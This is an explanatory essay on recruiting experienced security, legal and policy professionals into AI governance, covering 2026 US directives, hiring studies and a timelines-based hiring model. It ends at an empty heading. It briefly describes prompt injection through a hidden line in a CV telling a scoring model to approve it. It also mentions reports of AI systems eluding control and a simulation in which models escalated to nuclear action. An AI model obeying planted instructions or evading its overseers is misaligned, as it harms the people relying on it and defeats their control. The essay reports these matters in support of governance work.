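# Recruiting experienced national security, legal and policy professionals into AI governance

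## Who is recruited, by whom, and for what work

AI governance means the laws, policies, standards and company rules that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the work of making them. Much of that work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Organisations that do this work can train new entrants, who are students and recent graduates preparing for AI governance from the start of their careers. They can also recruit experienced hires, who have already spent roughly eight years or more in another profession such as defence, diplomacy, intelligence or law. An example of an experienced hire is a former arms-control negotiator who joins a think tank to study agreements on AI.

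Recruiting either kind is a form of field-building, which means increasing the number and quality of people and organisations in a field. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did in 2025. That total includes technical researchers, so fewer people work on governance. Most of the evidence about hiring experienced people comes from the United States and may not apply in Brussels or London, where the employers and hiring rules differ.

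### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is deliberate harm by people using AI, for instance in a cyberattack or in making a biological weapon. It is fairly familiar to people from law enforcement or intelligence because there is a culprit to identify and deter. US policy in 2026 treated misuse mainly as a matter of computer security. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers. Biology could come next. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technology specialists in government, cites the former White House adviser Dean Ball, who expects far-reaching effects in biology soon, and sceptics who answer that biological work depends much more on hands-on laboratory work.

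Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against the intentions of their developers or operators and nobody can reliably correct them. It can happen without a human enemy. In September 2026, after alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. As of early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the pact, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Officials and safety researchers can both want AI under control but have quite different threats in mind. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it when necessary, which is close to the opposite of loss of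 control. But the memorandum's firmest demand on the subject is that agencies make sure no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or alter it without the government's approval.

### Five kinds of employer

Government offices write the rules and carry them out. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, can issue a Binding Operational Directive, which every civilian agency must follow. Horizon reports that CISA issued one in response to the June executive order, requiring agencies to deal with their highest-risk software flaws within three days. An official who drafts such a directive has to judge how dangerous a flaw is and how fast a department with old systems and few engineers can fix it.

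Think-tank researchers work on the same kind of problem but can't order anything to be done. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) examined how quickly the US government could bring in outside AI experts during a crisis. One of its six recommendations was a National AI Reserve Corps, a pool of experts who would already hold security clearances when a crisis came. Seven months later, NSPM-11 ordered a similar reserve. The resemblance doesn't establish that the proposal led to the order, and it is generally difficult to tell whether think-tank work has influenced policy.

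Advocacy groups press for particular outcomes, though many organisations do both research and advocacy. For a policy analyst at EPIC, a privacy group, the work in June 2026 meant reading NSPM-11, a new presidential memorandum, and responding to it publicly. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) came out four days after the memorandum and argued that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's military is racing to integrate AI* criticised policymakers for not doing enough to bring technical talent into government.

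AI companies want people who can deal with governments. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, advertised for a National Security Policy Lead with at least ten years of national security work in government or the private sector. The person hired shapes the company's own policies on the security risks of its products and turns its technical teams' research on threats into policy proposals. For a second post, Anthropic wanted someone to be its main voice on cyber policy with the federal government and Congress. These jobs combine restraining a company's products with speaking for the company, and the two duties can conflict.

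Philanthropic funders choose which of the other projects get money. At Coefficient Giving, which 80,000 Hours describes as the largest funder of AI safety work, a grantmaker for US AI policy does short, practical research into whether a project deserves support and how much. The grantmaker may also look for founders to start new projects. Coefficient Giving welcomes familiarity with AI policy but will consider experience in national security, or a record of learning new subjects quickly, instead. In another advertisement, on the job site Jobera, the funder says it is particularly interested in people who have worked on policy in government.

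Anthropic and Coefficient Giving are rich employers, so their job advertisements are weak evidence about what a think tank with ten staff wants or can afford.

### How new entrants get in

A new entrant usually takes an introductory course, then a research fellowship, then a junior post. BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses with a staff of seven. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people and that nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. Some would presumably have done so without the courses. 80,000 Hours cautiously calculates that if the courses made each of those people only about 10 percent more likely to join the field, the effect would equal nearly 100 careers.

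The fellowship gives the newcomer a few months of research or policy work, usually under a mentor. One round of a three-month policy fellowship at the think tank IAPS drew thousands of applications, and GovAI's *DC Chief of Staff* advertisement reports nearly 20,000 applications to that research organisation's full-time fellowship. The newcomer then takes a first job, perhaps as a research assistant, or a placement. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), for example, encourages students and recent graduates to apply for a programme that places people in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years.

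Nobody seems to have a good count of how many people fellowships prepare for governance work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of evidence on hiring, found roughly 15 to 20 fellowships for governance and policy roles, with a combined output that it could only guess was in the mid-hundreds of graduates a year. 80,000 Hours cites estimates from the field-building groups Kairos and Constellation, which expected about 2,000 research fellows and only around 300 non-research fellows in 2026. The two sources divide the field differently, so their figures don't match, but both indicate that most fellows are training for research.

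The skills the review lists for governance work include knowing how agencies operate, building relationships across parties and sensing when a proposal has a chance. These are hard to learn from reading, so employers often expect candidates to have spent some time in a government institution. A good six-month fellowship can teach a graduate a great deal about AI risk, but it can't replace ten years in a ministry. The review also reports a high need for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge. That finding rests on unpublished data, and the review is less certain about governance than about any other part of the field. Formal requirements shrink the pool further. Many jobs require being in Washington or Brussels, and some require a particular citizenship, a clearance or a law degree.

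### Why demand rose in 2026

Washington's interest in frontier AI became urgent in spring 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials. According to Horizon, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent convened the chief executives of the largest banks the same day and called the model's capabilities a "step function change". Two presidential directives followed in June.

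The executive order, which Trump signed on 2 June, deals mostly with cyber defence. It also creates a category of "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) identifies with the help of a classified test of cyber capabilities. Several departments must design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this section authorises compulsory licensing. NSPM-11, dated 5 June, covers the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It tells them to adopt AI faster and to make sure that what they adopt is reliable and controllable. Between them the two documents spread work over much of the executive branch:

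| Office | Main tasks in the executive order | Main tasks in NSPM-11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treasury | Set up a clearinghouse to find and patch software flaws; help design the access framework | Contribute to a joint strategy on AI risk |
| NSA | Decide which models count as covered frontier models | Help AI companies secure their technology; develop testing methods |
| CISA | Issue cyber-defence directives; help hospitals, banks and local authorities get security tools | None by name |
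| Department of War | Strengthen its own cyber defences | Update its rules on autonomous weapons; buy AI models faster |
| Department of Energy | None | Apply AI to national security missions; help plan computing facilities |
| Director of National Intelligence | None | Give priority to collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI |
| State Department | None | Write a strategy for working with allies on foreign AI threats |
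| Office of Personnel Management | Expand cybersecurity hiring through US Tech Force, which places technologists in federal posts | Begin setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of outside experts |

Horizon notes that Treasury had very limited involvement in AI policy six months earlier, and that some agencies with important tasks had a handful of full-time AI staff at most. Work also came from outside the two documents. Within weeks, the Commerce Department used export controls, which it had mostly applied to chips and chip-making equipment, to restrict foreign access to a particular frontier model.

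The government was short of people for this work, partly because it had recently let many go. CISA had lost about a third of its staff over the previous year and was on its third acting director. In September, its recruits were waiting for security clearances, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). By late November, the agency had roughly 400 candidates in hiring or clearance procedures and planned at least 600 more hires, according to *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026). These thousand or so positions overstate the new demand for AI skills because CISA is partly refilling jobs it cut.

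The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which reportedly led much of the drafting of the executive order, was also short-staffed. In June it had a few dozen staff and had just lost some of those who worked on AI. It hired a senior official away from CISA that month, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency*, described the reshuffle that followed at CISA. Such a move helps one short-staffed office at the expense of another. In November the office's director left. Jay Clayton, already director of national intelligence and the president's AI czar, became acting director, Sabin reported. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News. When Trump announced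 a new AI task force in October, Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted that CISA had no visible part in it.

Ordinary hiring could not have closed the gap in time. The Institute for Law & AI found that even the government's expedited routes routinely take three to six months. The executive order set deadlines of 30 and 60 days, the last of which fell on 1 August. An office that opened an expedited search on the day Trump signed the order would have filled the post in September at the earliest.

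Horizon benefits from talk of a shortage because it places people in government, and it launched an AI Rapid Response Fellowship for experienced people in the same month as the two directives. But the claim has other support. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that the federal government lacked the staff, mandate and technical capacity to see major AI trends coming. The fall in CISA's headcount also suggests a shortage.

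It is harder to establish whether this was a shortage of experienced national security, legal and policy professionals in particular. The hiring provisions in both directives focus on technical people. NSPM-11 directs agencies to use special hiring and pay authorities for "technical AI talent", and the executive order calls for cybersecurity specialists. Neither is aimed at recruiting diplomats, lawyers or former officers. The demand for them has to come from the tasks, several of which are hardly technical: revising the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, working out a common approach with allies, and agreeing terms of access with companies that are free to refuse. Horizon's new fellowship accordingly takes policy people as well as engineers. None of this shows how much a diplomat or a lawyer could do in such a post without knowing much about AI.

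## What experienced professionals bring and what they lack

Someone who has spent fifteen years in a defence ministry generally knows how to get a government to make a decision, but rarely understands how an AI model works. Whether an AI governance organisation should hire them depends on how useful their knowledge of government is and how long they would need to learn the technical material. There is little published evidence on either question.

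### How each asset produces a result

Knowing how an institution makes decisions mostly helps people take a good idea to the right office. In Congress, for instance, one committee authorises a programme, but appropriations subcommittees control its funding. An advocate who wanted more money for the Commerce Department's AI testing centre could persuade every member of the authorising committee without changing the centre's budget. Employers told MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for AI safety researchers, that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch.

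Professionals with relationships in both parties can learn about objections early. A former Senate aide can call a counterpart in the other party and find out which clause would sink a bill before the draft circulates, while the clause is still easy to change. The same employers said that successful policy people could work with those who disagreed with them, accept partial wins and persist through frustrating procedures, and that strong analysts without these habits struggled.

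Credibility matters because an official with ten minutes for a meeting can't check a claim about AI and has to judge the person making it. A retired admiral who calls an AI targeting system unreliable will get a hearing that a 25-year-old with the same evidence may not. But credibility helps a mistaken claim as much as a correct one, so it becomes dangerous when the person who has it doesn't understand the subject.

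Experienced drafters notice how much can depend on a few words. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the government's early access to a model lasts "up to 30 days", so a company that offered two days would still comply with the wording. The period also ends when other trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. An experienced drafter would spot both points on a first reading, and someone with negotiating experience would see that the government still has to negotiate the actual number of days with companies that are free to refuse.

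Crisis experience is the hardest asset to value. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the April 2026 review of hiring evidence, lists tight deadlines and stressful, fast-moving work among the demands of governance jobs but does not examine crisis experience directly. The benefit would presumably come in the first hours after something goes wrong. If an AI agent broke into a hospital network, someone who had worked in an operations centre would know who can order a disconnection and how often first reports are wrong.

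Subject knowledge is useful when an old problem returns in a new form. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Experts built a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons they gave off, with little disruption to the site, as Fujimoto and Benz recount in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Work of this kind teaches people to look for a difference that both sides can measure and neither minds revealing. According to Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Hickey has applied this lesson to AI, arguing that a later agreement could be verified more easily if permitted and restricted systems were easier to tell apart technically.

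A counter-intelligence officer would see that the June order could create a target, because agencies may end up holding details of unreleased models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this concentration of sensitive material could attract malicious actors. The order mentions insider risk in only two words. Someone who has run leak investigations can turn those words into rules about who may log in and how to detect that a file has been taken.

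### What the hiring studies found

Employers seem to want these assets. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research in the last quarter of 2025. MATS chose the organisations based on its own view of the field, and the write-up summarises impressions without giving counts. Most of the interviews concerned technical research, and a smaller, unspecified number dealt with governance. Based on the governance interviews, the study found that the main skills gap in governance is policy knowledge combined with direct government experience. Interviewees considered much of that knowledge tacit, meaning that people acquire it by doing the work.

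This is weaker evidence for hiring experienced professionals than it may appear. The study examined how to prepare candidates for jobs, and it recommended placing them in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. An organisation could fill the same gap by hiring a former official or by sending a researcher to work in government for a year.

The April 2026 review supports the same conclusion, but it is not independent evidence because, outside its grantmaking section, it relies heavily on material from MATS. Its author had been around the field for four months and took the list of governance skills from five posts. The fullest public account of governance hiring in the review dates from 2023.

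*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also reports a dissenting view from a grantmaker in AI governance, who argued that years in political advocacy teach less than people assume because advocates rarely find out which of their actions worked. The grantmaker thought a committed young person with time to learn was usually the better choice. This conclusion favors people like the grantmaker, who entered the job early in a career, but the argument about feedback is good. It applies to some kinds of experience more than others. An official who drafts memos learns within days whether the legal office will clear each one, and after a hundred knows a great deal about clearance, but may never learn whether the policies made anyone safer. Experience should therefore help more with getting a policy adopted than with judging which policies should be adopted.

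A smaller inquiry in 2026 looked at generalist roles, meaning jobs in operations, organisation-building and research management. The researchers approached about 20 AI safety organisations and based their findings on seven conversations, one of them a follow-up with the same person, and one written answer. They were trying to enter the field as generalists themselves and acknowledged that this inclined them to see a gap. Their interviewees described plenty of motivated juniors and a shortage of senior people who know how businesses and government institutions work. Most of the interviewees came from field-building and governance organisations, but the jobs they discussed were mainly about running an organisation, so the findings may not apply to policy specialists such as treaty negotiators.

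MATS Research also found that AI tools raise the value of seniority, though the evidence comes mainly from engineering. Senior engineers notice when a coding tool has produced a bad design and correct it, whereas juniors more often accept the output and build on it until someone has to rewrite it all. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more people with judgement.

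The same could happen in policy work. A language model asked for a plan to regulate AI companies may produce a well-written one that gives a task to an agency with no legal power to perform it. A former agency official would catch this mistake, which a graduate might miss. But even a senior official will miss a bad paragraph about evaluations if they don't understand evaluations. The advantage that Teichman's interviewees described belongs to people who know the subject of the output, and experienced professionals who are new to AI governance know about half of that subject.

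### How a testing proposal becomes agency practice

In 2026 the US government turned pre-release testing of AI models from an idea into an official framework. The steps in that process show where an insider would have helped, for example, a hypothetical think tank that proposed such tests in the spring.

The proposal first needs a legal basis. Some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, which suggests a regulator that approves products before they go on sale. But a president can't create a compulsory permit system without an existing statute or a new law, as Just Security pointed out, and the courts would quickly stop any attempt to do so. Someone from an agency's legal office would have raised this at the first meeting. A think tank without such a person might have spent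 the spring designing licences, which the May draft and the June order both ruled out.

Then an office has to take responsibility for the task. The order put Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge and required them to consult several other offices, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST had been the obvious candidate to lead. The Congressional Research Service notes that it already had agreements to receive major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the NSA's role a significant choice because it gives an intelligence agency the lead in evaluating commercial AI. An insider would have asked early on which departments the White House trusted with the job and taken the proposal to them, rather than continuing to brief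 NIST as an outsider probably would have.

An executive order can fail even after its text is finished. Weeks before the June signing, the administration pulled an earlier version when technology leaders had already gathered at the White House for the ceremony, as Cooper, Cease and colleagues recount in *New AI Executive Order* (2026). Good contacts might have warned that someone senior objected, but they could not necessarily have removed the objection. The people who drafted the shelved version were presumably insiders themselves.

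When the order was signed, much remained to be settled in 60 days. The order didn't define the models it covered and came with no new money. Treasury's 2027 budget request included no specific request for funds for another of the order's projects, a clearinghouse for software flaws. A former budget official would know which existing accounts could lawfully pay for such work. Agencies also had to agree on terms with the companies. The Congressional Research Service expects developers that take part to face probing questions about a model's architecture and training data, so those developers will want limits on what testers may keep and share. Ropes & Gray thinks companies could come to be expected, in effect, to follow the voluntary arrangements. A negotiator who anticipated this could offer a company influence over the terms in return for joining early.

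Knowledge of who matters in government can go out of date almost as fast as knowledge of AI models. The administration finished the framework for testing AI models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It had more trouble keeping a stable team of testers. ABC News reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre got a new director in April who lasted only days, and that the centre had stopped publishing its research by November. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report in The Information, described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Geller reported that the president's new AI task force was to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators. An adviser whose best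 contacts in June were at Commerce or CISA would have found some of them less useful by October.

An insider would have saved time, mostly before the signature, though nobody can reliably estimate how many weeks. Government experience helps least with setting or disputing the threshold for a "covered frontier model", which requires knowing what the test measures.

### The technical gap

Most of what surprises newcomers about AI models comes from how they are trained. A developer starts with a large body of text and a network that contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A program repeatedly makes the network predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. Later stages favour answers that human graders or automatic checks score highly. No engineer writes down what the model will do in each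 situation, so when a model helps a criminal, an investigator can't trace the failure to a single faulty line, as they might trace a reactor accident to a faulty valve. Researchers are trying to work out what the weights do, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the methods can't yet produce conclusive evidence that AI experts would generally accept.

An evaluation scores a model on a set of tasks, and it is easy to read too much into the results. Success shows that the model can do those tasks under those conditions, but failure is weaker evidence, because the model may succeed a month later with a better prompt, more computing time or an extra software tool. The June order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could fall below the threshold and still be dangerous in biology. The Congressional Research Service adds that the review period may be too short to identify the risks.

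Results from simulated crises need particularly careful interpretation. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played military and foreign-policy decision-makers who could negotiate trade deals, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated at the start, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. The experiment shows that models can behave this way, but not how likely they would be to do so in a real command centre, where the instructions and safeguards would differ. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are also several generations old.

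Old test results are a poor guide to new models because capabilities change between releases. A new version may come from a larger training run, better data or changes to the final stages of training, and its developer learns what it can do largely by trying it out. An existing model can also gain abilities when someone connects it to new tools. In a weapons programme, by contrast, a contractor builds to a specification and a jump in performance usually takes years. The executive order followed reports of new hacking capabilities, according to Cooper and colleagues. A rule that names a particular model or fixes a test score may be obsolete by the time it takes effect. The order's drafters allowed for this by telling agencies to "develop and maintain" the benchmark.

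Model weights are a file, so a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Nothing is missing afterwards, and the copy works just as well. Copying the largest models takes time, because their weights can run to terabytes and a single terabyte takes more than two hours to move over a one-gigabit connection. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, overstates the speed for these models when it describes the copying as instant. Their size may also make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to detect, according to a study cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Once the file has been stolen, though, nobody can get every copy back. A counter-intelligence officer will grasp this at once, but a customs official used to seizing shipments may go on planning to recover what was stolen.

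Intended behaviour is hard to guarantee because graders can reward only what they see. Training may produce a model that behaves well in the cases they checked but differently in one they didn't think of. A procurement officer could copy the standard in NSPM-11, "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", into a contract, assuming a supplier could certify it the way it certifies a radio's range. Fujimoto and Benz believe current safety methods can't guarantee this for frontier models in military use. The officer can still demand useful terms, such as full test records and a limit on what the system may do without a person's approval.

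### Where cyber and nuclear analogies mislead

Experienced professionals can also bring wrong ideas. One example comes from cybersecurity, where specialists have known about SQL injection for nearly 30 years. In this attack, a visitor to a website types a command where the site expects a name, and the site passes it to its database, which can then carry it out. Programmers learned to prevent this by keeping commands and data separate, which removes the underlying flaw.

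Many experienced web-security professionals compare prompt injection to SQL injection, according to David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who considers the comparison dangerous. In a prompt injection, a job applicant might hide a line of text in a CV that tells the employer's language model, which is scoring applications, to approve it. The model has no separate channel for commands. It treats the employer's instruction and the CV as one run of tokens and predicts what comes next. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix, David C writes in the centre's 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. This is one official's observation, not a survey, but the mistake it describes is one that only people who already know about SQL injection can make.

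The habit of expecting a patch causes trouble more widely. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) says that researchers have known for over a decade that small changes to a picture can fool an image classifier, but have made little progress in preventing it. The patches that the executive order's clearinghouse will distribute are much better suited to flaws that AI finds in ordinary software than to flaws in an AI model.

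However, cybersecurity also has long-lived flaws that can't be patched, and people who have dealt with them are well prepared. David C recommends remedies they already know: giving the model few privileges, putting fixed limits on what it can do, and logging its activity. A model that reads email from strangers should have no more power than a stranger. Security veterans are right to want to limit the damage, but they are likely to go wrong when they promise to fix the underlying flaw.

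Nuclear analogies mislead in a different way, by suggesting that inspectors will have something to measure. Arms inspectors take physical measurements that independent experts can check against an agreed standard, and Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent that could detect harmful AI behaviour before it happens. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collected other differences. Private companies dominate AI development, whereas states controlled early nuclear work. AI also develops faster than institutions can respond, and governments share no view of its dangers comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima. Reputation differs too, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity*, because leadership in AI brings prestige and a country that shows restraint may look weak.

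A former negotiator may look for AI's equivalent of enriched uranium and settle on advanced chips. The comparison is useful up to a point, since chips are physical and few companies make them. But chips give off no radiation to detect, and controlling the ones that trained a model comes too late once someone has released its weights. Baker, whose work appears in both Hatz and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is more hopeful, arguing that with preparation, verifying AI agreements could become no harder than the verification states have already managed in nuclear arms control. This argument depends on inspecting hardware, so it supports a treaty that limits computing power more than one that limits what models may do.

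Arms-control veterans still have experience that is useful for AI. Hatz argues that there are lessons even in nuclear policies that won't transfer. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, in one scholar's reading, as an attempt to cement American dominance. That history is relevant to anyone drafting an AI agreement while one country is ahead. People who worked on less famous treaties may have more relevant training. Specialists in the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, have spent their careers on an agreement that nobody can properly check because it has no verification regime.

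### Whether a few weeks are enough

Several participants in the eight interviews said that, for most generalist roles, a competent senior professional can gain a working knowledge of AI safety in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. They described one organisation that hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions. Within weeks, this person had learned enough to make a very large difference to the organisation's efficiency.

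A field-builder who had run a small regional AI safety group didn't believe the general claim. The field-builder thought newcomers would need a great deal of individual mentoring, doubted that anyone provides it, and suspected that people who make the claim have low standards. The field-builder added that people in the field hold very different views of the world, and that a newcomer can reduce these views to a few bullet points and wrongly think they understand them.

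Neither side measured what newcomers knew after six weeks, and the two sides seem to mean different things by knowing enough. A few days would cover the basic facts about training, weights and evaluations. A liaison officer who also learned when to call in a technical colleague could plausibly be useful within a month. Learning to judge whether a company's test results support its claim that a model is safe takes longer, because tests can fall short in many ways. Learning to choose which risks an organisation should work on probably takes longest, because experts disagree and no procedure from a previous career will settle the question.

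According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, AI safety organisations can typically hire finance and legal staff from outside the field but usually want programme managers who already understand it. Participants in the eight interviews disagreed about research managers. One thought that a strong project manager without a research background would struggle, while another thought that seniority mattered more.

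Senior recruits' mistakes do more harm because they are less likely to be corrected. A supervisor will correct a graduate who misreads an evaluation, but a former deputy minister may be the supervisor. An employer could check a new recruit's progress after six weeks by giving them a developer's safety report and asking what it fails to prove.

### Courses, briefings and technical colleagues

An introductory course is the easiest way to fill gaps in technical knowledge. It can teach the vocabulary and basic facts in a few evenings, before the recruit starts the job. However, the material becomes outdated as new AI systems are released, and course designers leave things out. David C notes that even some courses for developers who build AI systems have no module on prompt injection.

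Briefings fit a senior person's schedule and can cover a model that came out last week. But they tend to give the listener conclusions with no way to check them, and the people who know most about a new model usually work for the company that sells it. Briefings are more useful as updates for someone who has already taken a course.

Pairing a veteran with technical staff catches mistakes in the work. When a former negotiator suggests an inspection clause, a technical colleague can explain right away whether an inspector could tell compliance from evasion, and the negotiator can explain whether the other side would ever sign. Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, want arms-control diplomats and AI researchers to work together in this way, with the researchers taking a leading role. They make this case in a position paper and did not test the arrangement. The placements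 in policy offices that MATS Research recommends would create similar pairs by bringing technical people to work alongside policy staff. In its study, MATS Research rates these placements far above policy projects that candidates complete in isolation.

Pairing an experienced professional with a senior technical researcher means paying two salaries, and the researcher is hard to find. Teichman's interviewees described a shortage of senior researchers with time to supervise others, and the quality of mentoring falls when each takes on too many people. A junior researcher is easier to hire but may defer to a retired ambassador when the ambassador needs correcting. A small organisation with one technical expert could instead have that person check every claim about a model's abilities or test results before it reaches an official.

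## How AI timelines change the choice between senior hires and new entrants

AI timelines are estimates, best given as probability distributions, of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. They affect hiring because policy staff take years to train. A graduate who starts a two-year master's degree in January 2027, then does a fellowship and a junior job, may not draft rules without close supervision until about 2031. If governments and AI companies make their most important decisions before then, the graduate will miss them. An experienced hire who could work on those decisions from 2027 would achieve more, even if the graduate eventually became the better analyst.

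This argument can fail in several ways. Some beginners become useful within a year. Many important decisions may come in the late 2030s, when today's graduates will be at their best and deputy ministers now in office will have retired. And experienced hires aren't immediately useful if they spend their first year waiting for a security clearance or learning what an evaluation measures.

### Weighting each period by importance and leverage

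Trevor Levin, who works on AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, proposed a way to weigh early decisions against late ones in *Timelines to what?* (2026), an article in the funder's newsletter, Multiplier. Levin's example is someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy, which would make them 40 percent more effective from then until the end of 2036. If they assume that AI will transform the world and their career will stop mattering at the end of 2033, a median forecast, the two options are equal. They would have seven years of work without the degree, or five years worth 1.4 each with it, which also comes to seven.

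Levin objects to treating the median date of 2033 as a deadline, since AI could arrive well before or well after it. The date when AI reaches some capability isn't quite the right date either, because the important decisions are spread over time. People have probably made some of them already. They will make others around the time AI becomes able to threaten human survival, and more after that if humanity survives. Levin therefore divides the future into periods and assigns each one a share of the total importance of these decisions.

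Forecasts by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, imply roughly a 25 percent chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by September 2028, and a 50 percent chance by March 2031. Yet in conversation he endorsed assigning only 15 percent of the importance of decisions to the period before 2029, and 40 percent to the period after 2036.

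Finally, Levin adjusts for leverage, meaning how much difference the same amount of work makes in each period. If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on its risks, so each of them counts for more. They can also aim better, because they already know which companies, techniques and politicians will be involved. If AI arrives late, world leaders and many others will probably have joined in. Levin multiplies the first period by three, leaves the middle two alone and divides the last by three:

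| Period | Importance | Leverage | Product | Final share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2029 | 15 | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–32 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–36 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40 | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

Dividing each product by their total, 103.3, gives the last column. Levin calls the result a DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage".

Adjusting for leverage reverses the conclusion about the master's degree. Without it, a student who takes the degree gives up the 15 percent of importance that falls before 2029 and gains 18 percent (40 percent of the 45 percent that falls between 2029 and 2036), so the degree comes out three points ahead. With leverage included, the student gives up 44 points and gains about 17. Levin compares skipping the degree to arriving at a fire immediately "with a less powerful hose".

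The multipliers are the weakest part of the method. Levin adapted them from a 2024 internal Coefficient Giving survey on a slightly different question, and warns that they may be "totally wrong". Levin also doubts that the field's current balance between short and long timelines is far off, and so does not argue for abandoning long-term investments.

### An experienced hire against a new entrant

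A think tank could use the same weights to compare a former defence official in their fifties with a recent graduate. The values in the next table are invented, and 1.0 stands for a fully effective policy analyst in a typical year of the period. The official starts at 0.8 because they have to learn about AI. Their value peaks around 2030, then falls as their contacts go out of date and retirement approaches. The graduate starts at 0.2 and keeps improving.

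| | Before 2029 | 2029–32 | 2033–36 | After 2036 | Score by importance alone | Score with leverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced hire | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| New entrant | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.86 | 0.58 |

Each score is the average of the four values, weighted by the share for each period. For instance, the official's score with leverage is 0.44 × 0.8 + 0.24 × 1.0 + 0.19 × 0.7 + 0.13 × 0.3, or 0.76.

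The graduate scores well above the senior hire on importance alone, but well below once leverage is included. The two scores are equal when the early multiplier is about 1.8 and the late one is 1/1.8. The graduate is therefore the better hire for anyone who thinks work before 2029 is only 1.5 times as effective as work in the early 2030s and who discounts late work by the same factor.

Discounting the late period also affects the comparison more than giving extra weight to the early one. Tripling only the first period's weight keeps the graduate ahead, 0.71 to 0.67, while dividing only the last period's weight by three puts the official very slightly ahead, 0.75 to 0.74. An advocate of experienced hires therefore has to believe that a policy analyst will make much less difference in 2040 than in 2030, not only that the next two years are urgent.

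Cost can reverse the result again. The official's score is about 1.3 times the graduate's, so an official who costs more than 1.3 times as much is worth less per dollar. Many former officials probably do cost that much, although a fair comparison would include the cost of training and supervising the graduate. Value per dollar matters less to an employer that has money to spend but can't find good people.

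A delay in placing the official is just as damaging. If recruitment and a security clearance take one of the two years before 2029, the official's value in that period falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and their score drops to 0.59, almost the same as the graduate's. The case for experienced people therefore depends heavily on placing them quickly.

### Whether short timelines really give more leverage

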